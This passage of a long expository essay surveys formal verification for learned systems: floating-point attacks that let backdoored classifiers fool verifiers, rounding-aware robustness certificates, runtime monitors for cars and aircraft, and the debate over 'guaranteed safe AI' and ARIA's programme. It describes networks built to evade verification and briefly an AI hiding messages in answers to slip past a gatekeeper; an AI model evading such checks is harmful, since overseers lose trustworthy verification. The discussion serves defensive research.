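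The group tested 8,500 versions of a simple network of this kind with three different solvers. Every version had a counterexample, but all three solvers always reported that there was none. The network's enormous weights look suspicious, but the verifier also failed in most cases on a disguised version with more ordinary weights.

They then added the unit to an existing digit classifier as a backdoor. When one corner pixel is slightly brighter than black, the altered classifier returns the next digit, such as 4 for an image of a 3. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, so the altered classifier scored 98.11% on the test images, the same as the original. MIPVerify should have detected the backdoor, because the change to the pixel is well within the permitted limit of 0.1. Instead, it reported that an attacker could cause an error on 4.38% of the images, the same figure as for the original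 network, when the correct figure was 100%.

Zombori and colleagues also found a simple defence, which is to change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The two huge numbers then no longer cancel. This permanently turns off the switch in about half of attempts. In the other half, the switch still works but leaves a signal too large for rounding to hide, and MIPVerify detected the problem on 98.3% of the test images. The noise did not change the accuracy of the original classifier or the verifier's verdict on any image. The group did not consider this a general solution because it expected other numerical attacks to be possible.

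A failure like this is very unlikely to arise by itself. Training would have to produce two huge, exactly opposite contributions and a small signal that depends on them, and the noise experiment suggests that trained networks hardly depend on such fine cancellations. The result matters to anyone who uses a verifier to vet a network from a supplier they don't trust. An authority that relied only on MIPVerify's reports would have approved this network.

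### Correct bounds for the wrong program

MIPVerify's solvers made rounding errors of their own. To avoid such errors, some verifiers round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, which guarantees that the exact result lies between them. *TorchLean* cites an argument by Szász and colleagues (2025) that this rounding is not enough, because a verifier can be sound for the real-number network but unsound for the deployed program.

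For the sum at the start of this section, a verifier that subtracts first gets 0, adds 1 and returns 1 as both the lower and upper bound. This is correct for real numbers, and the verifier has made no rounding error. But a program that adds from left to right returns 0, which is outside the bounds. A verifier that followed the program's order and rounded outwards would get a range from 0 to 8, which contains both answers.

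Szász and colleagues exploited this gap with malicious classifiers that detect where they are running. With the same weights, such a classifier follows the theoretical model in one environment and swaps its two classes in another. They argue that every sound verifier they know of gives wrong results for such networks. As with the hidden switch, the failure is deliberately designed, so it shows what a hostile supplier could do but not how often ordinary networks fail. It broadens the threat, because a network that a buyer tested thoroughly on one machine could still fail on another.

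One response is to fix the order of every operation. *TAO* mentions libraries whose operations give reproducible results, and systems that log rounding decisions so that a different graphics processor can replay a computation exactly. Both slow computation and take engineering effort. A fixed order ensures that the program computes one definite function, but the verifier still has to analyse that function rather than its real-number counterpart. Zombori and colleagues suspected that an attacker could exploit any fixed order that the verifier did not model.

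Some researchers therefore verify the implementation itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* describes studies that write the network as a program, usually in C, and treat its verification as a software problem. Formal floating-point semantics, such as the model of 32-bit arithmetic that TorchLean defines in Lean, similarly let a theorem in a prover refer to rounded results. In either case, the guarantee holds for one implementation, and the owner has to check again before moving the network to a processor that calculates differently.

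### Adding rounding to the certificate

Another approach is to bound the error that rounding could cause, whatever the order of operations, and require that much extra margin. Murray (2026) developed such a bound in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* after testing the certifier he had built with Tobler and Syeda.

Murray first tested whether rounding could break a certificate. For each of the three image networks, he collected 30 certified images with a differently classified neighbour within the certified radius. The radii ranged from about 0.00000004 to 0.000002, far too small to matter in practice. When he ran the networks with 16-bit numbers, the radii rose to between about 0.0004 and 0.009.

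He then tested certificates at the radii a user would normally request, 0.141 to 0.3. For every certified test image, he searched within the radius for another image that the program classified differently. He found none for any of the three networks. The search could have missed such images, but most certificates have far more margin than rounding can remove.

For the last test, Murray altered the networks by adding large constants in one layer and subtracting their effect in the next. With exact arithmetic, the constants cancel almost perfectly and the certificates barely change. With 32-bit numbers, they leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The altered digit network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%. The old certifier certified 9,549 of its answers at radius 0.3, and Murray refuted 24 of those certificates. He refuted 204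 certificates (2.5%) for the altered clothing network and 370 (7.9%) for the altered photograph network. The test images were unmodified, unlike Jia and Rinard's dimmed digits, but the networks had been deliberately altered to cause these errors.

Murray's new certifier accepts an answer only if, for every competing class:

> gap in the program's scores − ε · L − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

As before, ε is the radius and L is the Lipschitz bound. E₁ bounds the effect of rounding on the gap at the original input, and E₂ bounds it at every input within the radius. The proof needs both because it goes from the program to the exact network and back. Subtracting E₁ from the program's gap at the original input gives a lower bound on the exact gap there. Moving the input within the radius can reduce the exact gap by at most ε · L, and the program's gap at the new input can be lower than the exact one by at most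 E₂. If the program's original gap is greater than E₁ + ε · L + E₂, its answer cannot change.

The certifier calculates E₁ and E₂ layer by layer. At each layer, it multiplies the error so far by the largest factor by which the layer can amplify it, then adds the largest rounding error the layer itself can cause. The bound holds for any order of summation. A user who can run the network with 64-bit numbers before deployment can replace some of these worst-case values with measurements.

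The new certifier rejected every certificate that Murray had refuted and accepted none for the altered networks at the usual radii. The table shows how much the extra margin lowers the percentage of test inputs certified robust for normally trained networks.

| Network | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included, worst case | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
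| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |

For the digits, the new certifier confirms all but 9 of the 9,574 old certificates. This is stronger evidence about ordinary networks than the failed search, because it rules out failures that no search would find. For the photographs, 1,317 old certificates remain unconfirmed even with measurements, though they may still be true. Rounding errors grow with the size of the input, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, while the permitted change is small. A handwritten-character recognition network with the same hidden layers lost only 1.16 percentage points in the worst-case version.

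At 16-bit precision, the method's bounds are so loose that it certifies nothing. It covers only fully connected networks, and its guarantee assumes standard rounding, so a program that uses a method such as Winograd's would need a new analysis. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. ERAN, an older verifier that also accounts for rounding, did worse in his comparison. In its 32-bit mode, it certified almost nothing on four of five networks, even though it had a smaller set of changes to cover.

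### Changes outside the radius

A certificate that accounts for every rounding error still covers only the input changes that its definition allows. For the digit images in Jia and Rinard's experiment, no pixel could change by more than 0.1. Dimming an image by 15% exceeds this limit, because it lowers a white pixel from 1 to 0.85. Rotating a digit slightly can move a white stroke onto a black pixel and change that pixel's value by up to 1.

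In Jia and Rinard's tests, the verifier CROWN certified 29 of 32 images of digits at their original brightness but none of the dimmed versions, even though the network still classified the dimmed digits correctly. They had chosen the brightness to be difficult for a verifier, so the drop exaggerates the effect of ordinary dimming. But a darker room could cause this kind of change, without an adversary altering individual pixels.

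An engineer who expects dimmer light can state that as a separate property. In the small network, dimming the input (1, 0.5) to a fraction α of its brightness gives (α, α/2), for which y = α, so the answer stays "dog" at any brightness above zero. A proof that each input can change by up to 0.3 covers dimming only down to 70%. Rotation by a limited angle also has an exact description, though the calculation is harder. For fog or rain, the engineer would first need a formula for how the weather alters an image, and the proof would cover only weather that follows the formula.

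No such formula exists for an object that was absent from the training data. A network whose only classes are "dog" and "wolf" must classify a fox as one or the other, and a certifier may certify the answer as robust. Certifiers also certify wrong answers about familiar kinds of data. Of the 500,000 particle-physics inputs in Murray's tests, about 101,000 received a certificate of robustness for the wrong class when he ignored rounding, and accounting for rounding would not have corrected those answers.

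## Proving the system around a learned component

A learned model's task often has no exact definition to prove the model against. Some researchers therefore prove nothing about the model, or only one small property, and prove that the system around it stays safe anyway. They have done this mainly for machines such as cars and aircraft, whose safety depends on a few quantities that instruments can measure.

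### One more control cycle

Suppose a neural network drives a car towards an obstacle. At least once every T seconds, it chooses between accelerating at a rate A and braking at a rate B. While the car is moving, a program called a runtime monitor checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones. The monitor always permits braking, but it permits acceleration only if the car could accelerate for T seconds and still stop before the obstacle.

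At a speed of v, the car travels vT + AT²/2 during that cycle and reaches a speed of v + AT. Braking from there takes a further (v + AT)²/(2B). Adding the two distances gives the monitor's test:

> v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + vT) ≤ distance to the obstacle

With v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the left-hand side is about 11.4 m. The braking distance from the current speed accounts for 10 m, and the extra cycle adds the other 1.4 m.

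If the obstacle is 12 m away, the monitor lets the network accelerate. A tenth of a second later, the car is moving at 10.2 m/s with 10.99 m left. Accelerating for another cycle and then braking to a stop would take about 11.8 m, so the monitor brakes regardless of the network's output. The car stops after another 10.4 m, almost 0.6 m short of the obstacle.

The proof uses the invariant that the braking distance, v²/(2B), never exceeds the distance to the obstacle. This has to be true at the start. Braking keeps it true because each metre travelled shortens both distances by a metre. The test keeps it true when the car accelerates. By induction, the car never hits the obstacle, whatever the network chooses.

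KeYmaera X is a theorem prover for systems of this kind, which combine a program's separate decisions with continuous motion. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes its logic, differential dynamic logic, in which the formula [α]P means that P holds in every state the system α can reach. The theorem about the car has the form:

> safe start → [(control; motion)*] no collision

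The star stands for any number of repetitions. "Control" is a list of permitted choices, each with its condition, and "motion" is a set of differential equations. ModelPlex, a tool in KeYmaera X, turns such a list into a monitor that can run in the car.

### Learning behind a monitor

A reinforcement-learning program learns which actions are good by trying them, so it may do damage before it has learned anything. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a monitor, or shield, that gives the learner a list of safe actions at each step. The safety rule then holds during and after training, however slowly the learning converges. Exploration in Q-learning is also less dangerous, because the learner tries only the actions on the list.

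The 2017 shields enforced rules written in temporal logic. In 2018, Nathan Fulton and André Platzer instead used a safety proof from KeYmaera X, which let them reason about continuous motion. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the two monitors their method needs. The controller monitor applies tests like the one for the car. The model monitor checks whether the system behaves as the differential equations allow, because the safety proof applies only if it does.

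Fulton and Platzer tried the method on a simple simulation of a car with adaptive cruise control. They proved that the safety theorem holds for the learner as long as it takes only permitted actions and the model fits, and they reported that it kept the performance benefits of learning. If the model monitor detects a mismatch, the theorem no longer applies, and the learner stops optimizing for efficiency and tries to return to a situation that the model covers.

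Suppose the road is wet and the tyres allow braking at only B = 3 m/s². From 10 m/s, the car needs 16.7 m to stop, but the monitor still permits acceleration 11.4 m from the obstacle. The theorem no longer applies, because its model assumed stronger braking. In the example above, the car begins to brake at 10.2 m/s. After a tenth of a second, it should have slowed by 0.5 m/s but has slowed by only 0.3 m/s, so a model monitor could raise the alarm at once. By then, the obstacle is 10 m away and the car needs more than 16 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 6 m/s.

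An engineer can avoid this by putting B = 3 into the test from the start. The car then needs 18.35 m to accelerate for one more cycle even on dry roads, where it drives more cautiously than necessary. Later work tries to recover some of the lost performance. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses several models, each with its own proof. A car could start with one model for dry roads and one for wet roads, and accelerate only if doing so is safe under both. Once it has braked at 5 m/s², it can discard the wet-road model, which is inconsistent with that observation. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) leaves quantities such as B open in the proof and uses measurements to narrow them down as the system runs, so the monitor gradually becomes less strict. Because measurements are noisy, the guarantee is then partly statistical.

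These methods still need the right model to be among the candidates, and they need a numerical distance to the obstacle. A radar may provide one, but if a second neural network estimates the distance from a camera image, the theorem depends on that estimate. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* covers this case by running an object detector on the images and passing the objects' positions to the monitor. If the detector misses the obstacle, the monitor will permit the car to accelerate into it, because the safety proof assumes that the learned detector is correct.

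### Advice to pilots in ACAS X

The best-known use of this logic on an industrial system concerns ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed for large aircraft. The system tells pilots to climb, descend or hold back when another aircraft comes too close. Its designers calculated most of its advice by solving a Markov decision process with penalties for collisions and needless alerts, and stored the result in a very large table. This advice is best only on average, so it can still be bad in individual situations.

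Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues looked for those situations in work published from 2015 onwards. They did not try to prove the table correct. They worked out the region of positions and speeds in which a given piece of advice is safe, and proved in KeYmaera's logic that aircraft following safe advice do not collide. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which revisits the proof, gives the theorem in this form:

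> (initial conditions and safe advice) → [((new advice, if safe, or no change); acceleration; motion)*] no collision

In a simplified example of such a region, two aircraft at the same height will pass each other in 10 seconds and must be at least 100 feet apart vertically when they do. One flies level, and the pilot of the other gets the advice to climb at 25 feet per second. If the pilot takes 5 seconds to react and the aircraft then climbs at that rate immediately, it gains 125 feet, so the advice is safe. With 8 seconds left, it gains 75 feet, so the advice is unsafe. The real regions also allow for the time an aircraft takes to reach its climbing rate.

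Jeannin and colleagues described each region in two ways. The implicit description closely follows the definition of safety, requiring the aircraft to be far enough apart at every future moment. It is easy to read and suits a proof, but a program can't check every moment. The explicit description is a longer list of formulas that a program can evaluate. Once a prover has confirmed that the two descriptions agree, the safety theorem also holds for the explicit one, and the program can use it to test the table's advice in a huge number of situations.

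Jeannin and colleagues compared the regions with the version of ACAS X then under development and found situations in which the system gave advice that their theorem did not support. These counterexamples are useful because designers can replay and judge each one as a concrete encounter. Not all of them lead to collisions, because the simplest version of the theorem covers only whether advice would be safe if no further advice followed, and ACAS X may correct itself a few seconds later. Jeannin and colleagues therefore extended the analysis to sequences of advice.

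The proof has its own assumptions, including limits on the pilot's reaction time. Early models also assumed that the other aircraft would barely change course. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) drops that assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two independent players. It proves that, under stated conditions, the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision. This is a weaker result about ACAS X itself, because the system still has to recommend that manoeuvre.

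### A contract for a neural controller

A monitor overrules the network when necessary. Another option is to prove, before the car is driven, that the monitor will never need to. For the braking car, the network would only have to brake whenever the monitor's test fails. This condition doesn't cover comfort, speed or route. It is a contract between the network and the rest of the system, and a network verifier can check it for the final parameters.

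The test contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Samuel Teuber and colleagues solved this in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) with a verifier that handles polynomials. They took the contract from a safety proof in differential dynamic logic, so a network that meets it has a safety guarantee for unlimited time. They tested the method on neural networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice. In some scenarios they proved the networks safe, and in others they mapped all the regions where the contract fails. This is more useful than a verdict of "unsafe" alone, because a developer can retrain the network on those regions or add a monitor for them.

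According to Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, one step of that work remained on paper. A network verifier had proved the contract and KeYmaera X had proved the system, but people had joined the two results by hand. If the verifier and the prover had used different units or a different order of inputs, no program would have noticed. Daggitt and colleagues, who include Teuber, address this with a language called Vehicle. The user writes the contract once, and Vehicle translates it into a loss function for training, a query for the network verifier Marabou, and a statement for an interactive theorem prover. The full argument has two parts:

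> The network N satisfies the contract.
>
> For every function f that satisfies the contract, the system with f as its controller is safe.

Marabou verifies the first line, and the prover proves the second, which does not contain the network's parameters. Changing the network therefore requires only rerunning Marabou.

Their running example is a car in a crosswind. In each time step, the wind changes by at most 1 unit and pushes the car sideways, and a sensor reports the car's position with an error of at most 0.25. The network reads the latest measurement m and the previous one m₀, and changes the car's sideways velocity. The car must stay within 3 units of the centre line. The contract is:

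> if |m| ≤ 3.25 and |m₀| ≤ 3.25, then |N(m, m₀) + 2m − m₀| < 1.25

Under the contract, the network's output may be anything within 1.25 of a simple steering rule, m₀ − 2m. Substituting this into the equations of motion cancels the car's current position and velocity. Its next position equals the change in the wind, minus twice the latest sensor error, plus the previous sensor error, plus the network's deviation from the rule. That is less than 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 1.25 = 3, so the car is still on the road. The next measurement is then at most 3.25, so the contract applies again and the car stays on the road forever. By contrast, tools that calculate all reachable positions step by step usually guarantee safety only for a limited time.

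Daggitt and colleagues proved this theorem in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. None of the four provers checks the network. In Isabelle, for example, the contract is an assumption about an unspecified controller, and in Imandra it is an axiom. The trusted base therefore includes Marabou and Vehicle's translation. Daggitt and colleagues hope to import Marabou's certificates through the Imandra checker described earlier, which would remove much of that trust. Rounding is also still a gap.

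The larger example is a device that gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin. A network chooses each dose from the drug's current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. The theorem, which took about 1,200 lines of Rocq, states that the concentration never exceeds a safe limit, whatever the number of doses. The network's contract requires that the current concentration plus the highest level the new dose alone would produce must not exceed the limit. If the limit is 40 and the current level is 25, the network may choose any dose that adds at most 15 at its peak.

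This suffices only if the current concentration is already falling when the next dose arrives, so the theorem requires the device to wait at least as long between doses as a dose takes to peak. The theorem also treats the body as a single container of blood, which Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The verified network was trained on simulated patients, and its contract covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, so a patient with a fever of 41 °C falls outside it. The contract also doesn't require the treatment to work, so a network that always chose a dose of zero would meet the limit.

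Daggitt and colleagues believe this is the first proof in a general-purpose prover that a device with continuous dynamics and a neural controller stays safe indefinitely. It demonstrates the method convincingly because the network's contract is small enough to verify and the prover handles everything else. A person who understands the physics still has to choose the contract. In both examples, the safe range was a single number.

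### The same design for general AI

The monitored car needs a model of its motion, a definition of a collision, and a proof that connects the two to the permitted actions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose the same arrangement for much more capable systems. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

- The **world model** is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
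- The **safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- The **verifier** produces a certificate that the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model.

The AI would propose actions rather than take them directly. An AI that helped run a power grid, for instance, might propose a schedule for the power stations. The verifier would check that no line could overload under any demand the world model allows. Operators would use the schedule only if it passed, and nobody would need to understand how the AI had found it.

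Nora Ammann, who later directed a British research programme on the idea, explains in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the guarantee can be a probability, such as a chance of at most 1% that part of a plant will overheat. It can also be weaker, for example an estimate that is certain to become correct if the computation runs long enough. Ammann also considers an AI that hides something harmful in an otherwise correct answer. If the verifier requires a proof that the answer is the only correct one, the AI can only give that answer or decline, so it has no room to hide a message. Because few engineering problems have only one solution, Ammann suggests that the verifier could instead limit how much freedom the AI has in choosing among solutions.

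Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, had made a much stronger claim in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). They argued that proof is the only route to controllable artificial general intelligence, because even a superintelligent system cannot do what is provably impossible. In their scheme, computer chips would run only programs that carry a proof of safety, DNA synthesis machines would make only sequences proven safe for people, and drones would fly only with a similar proof. A terrorist trying to build and release a virus would then fail at every stage.

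### Modelling the physical world

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. In one of his examples, engineers used formal tools to look for faults in the design of the landing computer for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. The result did not cover the landing itself or even rule out a short circuit in the computer. Dickson also points out that no self-driving car comes with a proof that it won't crash, although manufacturers have had strong commercial reasons to prove their cars safe and the cars are simpler than most of the threats that concern Tegmark and Omohundro.

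Ammann replies that a model can be inexact and still support a valid guarantee. It has to include everything that could happen, but it may also include things that couldn't. For example, a model of the braking car that assumes braking of at least 3 m/s² describes neither dry nor wet roads precisely, but a proof based on it holds for both. The same reasoning partly answers another objection, that a model needs complete data about the starting conditions. The monitor doesn't need the car's exact speed if it has an upper limit.

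This is a good reply where somebody can establish the limits, but it does not explain how to find them in an open environment. Ice may reduce braking to 1 m/s², and an engineer who has never measured a car on ice has no proof that 3 m/s² is low enough. Ammann's example of a useful abstraction, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, has the same gap. The simulation imitates the bat's soft rubber with three extra springs. This was good enough for the robot to beat most people, but she notes that nobody has proved how large the simulation's errors can be.

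Ammann therefore adds a runtime monitor that compares the world with the model and hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup when they diverge. Such designs can also reduce the amount of proof, because the verifier only has to show that the backup (the brake, in the braking car) could still take over after the next step or two, rather than that the AI's plan will be safe for years.

One commenter on Ammann's post considers monitoring an excellent idea but argues that it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee depends on a condition that the monitor checks. The more serious problem is that the alarm can come too late, as in the wet road example. The design also needs a backup that is safe to switch to. A car can stop, but shutting down a power grid is itself harmful, and there is no such backup once somebody has released a virus.

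Dickson also asks how anyone can know that a proof applies to the machine in front of them, since its circuits may differ from the design or contain a back door. Ammann answers that cryptographic signatures can tie a certificate to a particular system, provided the hardware resists tampering. That condition is demanding. In her later plan for the British programme, she still lists the transfer of trust between organisations as an open challenge.

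### Specifying harm

Even a perfect world model would not settle which outcomes to forbid. Dickson argues that, in the case of the DNA synthesis machine, predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body in detail for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell.

Ammann proposes a narrower specification. To guarantee that a virus cannot infect people, it would be enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. This would forbid some useful gene therapies, so she suggests that laboratories also develop antibodies against the risky sequences and refuse only those for which they find none. She admits that this is beyond current capabilities. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*,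 says it is much further off and would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

The narrower specification, "this virus cannot enter a human cell", is more exact than "this sequence is harmless", but it covers less. Dickson notes that somebody could use gene-editing tools to insert a harmful sequence into human cells even if it could not get in by itself. A virus that destroyed wheat would also meet the specification. Each added condition rules out one route to harm, but the list of conditions has no obvious end, unlike the list for a sorting function.

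Dickson's other example is misinformation. A genuine photograph can mislead people if somebody presents it out of context, so no property of the photograph alone determines whether it is misinformation. Ammann largely concedes this point. She does not think the approach suits chatbots, which lack an accepted specification of a harmless answer, and she does not recommend it where the outcome depends on what particular individuals will do. She expects it to work better for power grids, supply chains and other systems that engineers already understand well.

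That concession is awkward for the larger proposal, which Ammann says is meant for AI systems that may be too dangerous to talk to directly, partly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post asks how anyone could build a model of human psychology that includes everything people might do, or write a specification that rules out manipulation. One answer would be to let the AI produce only things that a verifier can check fully, such as software or a schedule for a power grid. The commenter then asks what share of valuable work that would leave. Ammann replies that many narrow applications could add up to broad coverage, which is possible but not yet supported by examples.

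Some of the disagreement is about what the proponents promised. Dickson says they expect failure rates of 0%. Agustín Martínez Suñé, a computer scientist who now works on the British programme, calls this unfair, because a specification may allow a small probability of harm as long as the verifier can put a limit on it. That is correct for Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, but Tegmark and Omohundro do write of making disasters provably impossible. In his reply to Dickson, Omohundro emphasises the more limited aim of protecting software, cryptography and hardware against attacks by AI. He adds that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design new ones to be verifiable. The braking car was designed this way, and the approach is plausible for a chip or a firewall, but nobody can redesign a human cell to make it easier to verify.

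The objections therefore don't undermine the design for systems with well-measured limits, a short list of forbidden states and a safe backup. They are strong reasons to doubt that the design could control a general-purpose AI that affects the world through biology, politics or conversation.

### ARIA's change of course

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put the most money into testing the proposal. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple and covered tools for writing world models and proofs, machine learning to train AI systems to use those tools, and applications. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work behind a gatekeeper with mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only that way. In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers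 awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reported that nine teams would work on guarantees for applications.

Dalrymple then stopped the machine-learning part shortly before applications for its main phase closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he explains that the leading AI models had improved faster than he expected, so a special team to develop these abilities no longer seemed worthwhile. The agency put the £18 million set aside for that team into the tools instead.

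ARIA then scaled back the applications. Its *Safeguarded AI* announces that the agency will not hold the planned second funding round for physical systems such as energy grids, though it let the existing projects finish. One of them, on pharmaceutical supply chains, has interviewed more than 80 professionals and built models of the supply process. The agency explains that the gatekeeper made sense if the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, a hypothesis it now considers false. People who can use a powerful model directly don't need to go through a gatekeeper.

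By May 2026, Ammann had succeeded Dalrymple as director, and Dalrymple had become an adviser. Ammann writes in the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI*, that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It is building open-source tools with which large numbers of AI agents can write models, programs and proofs, in the hope that proof will become practical for ordinary software. Ammann expects people to spend their effort on the specifications and assumptions, because the many machine-written proofs will depend on them.

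The agency has since chosen eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code that runs on millions of Android devices. The agency also accepts new proposals on a rolling basis. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists awards of £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team and gives the next deadline as 31 October 2026.

This change of course is not evidence that guaranteed safe AI fails in physical systems, because the agency cancelled the larger round of projects that would have tested it. It does not support the original claim either, because the programme has moved to the area where Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds had the fewest objections, since a program's behaviour is already symbolic. Hatfield-Dodds favours verified software but denies that it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. The programme is due to end in late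 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether it will fund another round of applications before then.

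## Verified software in use: defects, costs and proofs written by AI

ARIA's revised programme depends on verified software becoming common. Researchers have tested some of the best-known verified programs as hard as they test ordinary ones. Most of the errors they found were in unverified code, in models of hardware or networks, or in specifications.

### Defects in verified programs and provers

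CompCert is an optimising C compiler with a proof in Rocq that the assembly code it produces behaves as the source program does. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested it alongside ordinary compilers. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 new bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without a warning.

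CompCert's errors came from two parts of its trusted base. Some were in the front end, which translated the source text into the simplified C where the theorem began, and which had no proof at the time. Others came from the model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a memory offset, but the model omitted this limit, so CompCert could produce an offset that did not fit. Its developers had relied on the assembler, the next program in the chain, to reject such values, and it did. Yang and colleagues then tested a newer version for about six years of processor time and never found it producing wrong code. This is strong evidence for the proof, because the same method had found errors in every other compiler tested, often in the optimisation stages that CompCert's theorem covers.

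In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems that keep copies of data on several computers. By reading the code and testing it, they found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Eleven concerned the unverified layer that connects the protocol to the network and the disk. One system, for example, assumed that the network would never deliver the same packet twice, so a duplicate could leave the copies inconsistent. Three bugs were in specifications. The last two were in the verification tools, one of which could report a program as verified if something interrupted the prover. Several of the 16 bugs could crash a server or return wrong data.

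Provers themselves have had faults. In 2015, Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu showed that Isabelle accepted certain circular definitions from which a user could derive a contradiction, and therefore any claim. The fault was in the kernel's check on definitions, and the developers repaired it. A more recent case involves Lean's native_decide command, which runs compiled code. Lean finds this code by name and does not check that it matches the current definitions. *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) reports a proof that used the command for about 478,000 processor-hours. The researchers compiled a toy checker, changed its definition, and got Lean to accept a proof of "false". The kernel was not at fault, because native_decide bypasses it. To guard against such a mismatch in their real proof, they picked about 1% of the calculations and repeated roughly half of those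 with Lean's interpreter, which does not use the compiled library but is 45 to 200 times slower.

### Proofs before an authority

The Common Criteria for computer security have seven levels for grading products, and the higher levels require formal models. The chip maker Infineon used Isabelle to build such a model of its SLE 88 smart-card processor, as David von Oheimb and colleagues described in the early 2000s. They modelled how the chip keeps programs out of each other's memory and proved that the model met the security requirements. They also pointed out that if two addresses can lead to the same place in memory, a rule attached to one address does not protect what a program can reach through the other. The proof covered only the model, so evaluators still had to judge by other means whether the chip matched it.

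Evaluators also need to know what a proof assumes. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the research institute Inria have published rules for using Coq in these evaluations that require developers to account for the axioms they rely on. Regulators outside computer security have also accepted verified tools. The engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen used CompCert to compile control software for emergency generators in nuclear power plants. The approval was based on CompCert's proof and on tests of the parts the proof doesn't cover, which were sensible given what Yang and colleagues had found.

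Aviation has accepted proofs about conventional software since at least 2011, when DO-333 was published as a supplement to the software standard DO-178C. Under DO-333, a developer can replace some tests with formal analysis after justifying the method and its assumptions. But developers are also expected to trace code back to requirements under DO-178C, and they cannot trace an individual weight in a neural network to a requirement. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024) addresses this problem in *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications*, a concept paper about systems that assist people or work with them. The agency asks developers to define the model's operating conditions, show that the data represent them, and verify the trained model. Formal methods are one possible way to check that small input changes do not cause large changes in the output. The paper does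 not cover models that keep learning in service. In November 2025, the agency published a first proposal to turn such guidance into regulatory material.

An aviation authority would therefore treat a robustness proof, like those for image classifiers, as one item in a larger file. The developer would still have to show that the training data include fog if the aircraft will fly in fog.

### What proofs cost by hand

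Abdulaziz and Kurz's SAT encoding required 17,500 lines of proof, about 15 for each line of generated code. The seL4 operating-system kernel has about 8,700 lines of C, and its original correctness proof has about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or about 23 for each line of C. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the seL4 proof took roughly twenty person-years. Klein and colleagues, who carried out the proof, reported in 2009 that about nine of those person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse.

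Testing had found 16 defects in the C code before the proof began, and the proof uncovered another 144. More testing might have found some of these, but few teams spend eleven person-years, the effort the proof took, on testing a program of that size.

If the quadratic growth that Abdulaziz cites held between these two projects, seL4 would have needed more than 900,000 lines of proof, because it has about seven times as much code. It needed less than a quarter of that. The comparison is rough, because one project generated its program from Isabelle and the other verified handwritten C. The best-known measurement behind the claim, made by Daniel Matichuk and colleagues in 2015, compares individual lemmas rather than whole projects. In several large Isabelle projects, including parts of seL4, they found that the length of a lemma's proof grows roughly with the square of the size of its statement,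 counting all the definitions the statement relies on.

Proofs about programs such as operating systems can be expected to grow faster than linearly with program size, because they must show that every function preserves every invariant. A system with 10 functions and 10 invariants requires 100 cases, and one with 20 of each requires 400. Developers can reduce the number of cases by dividing a program into parts that cannot affect each other, so quadratic growth is a risk mainly for programs that are not divided this way.

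### The price of machine-written proofs

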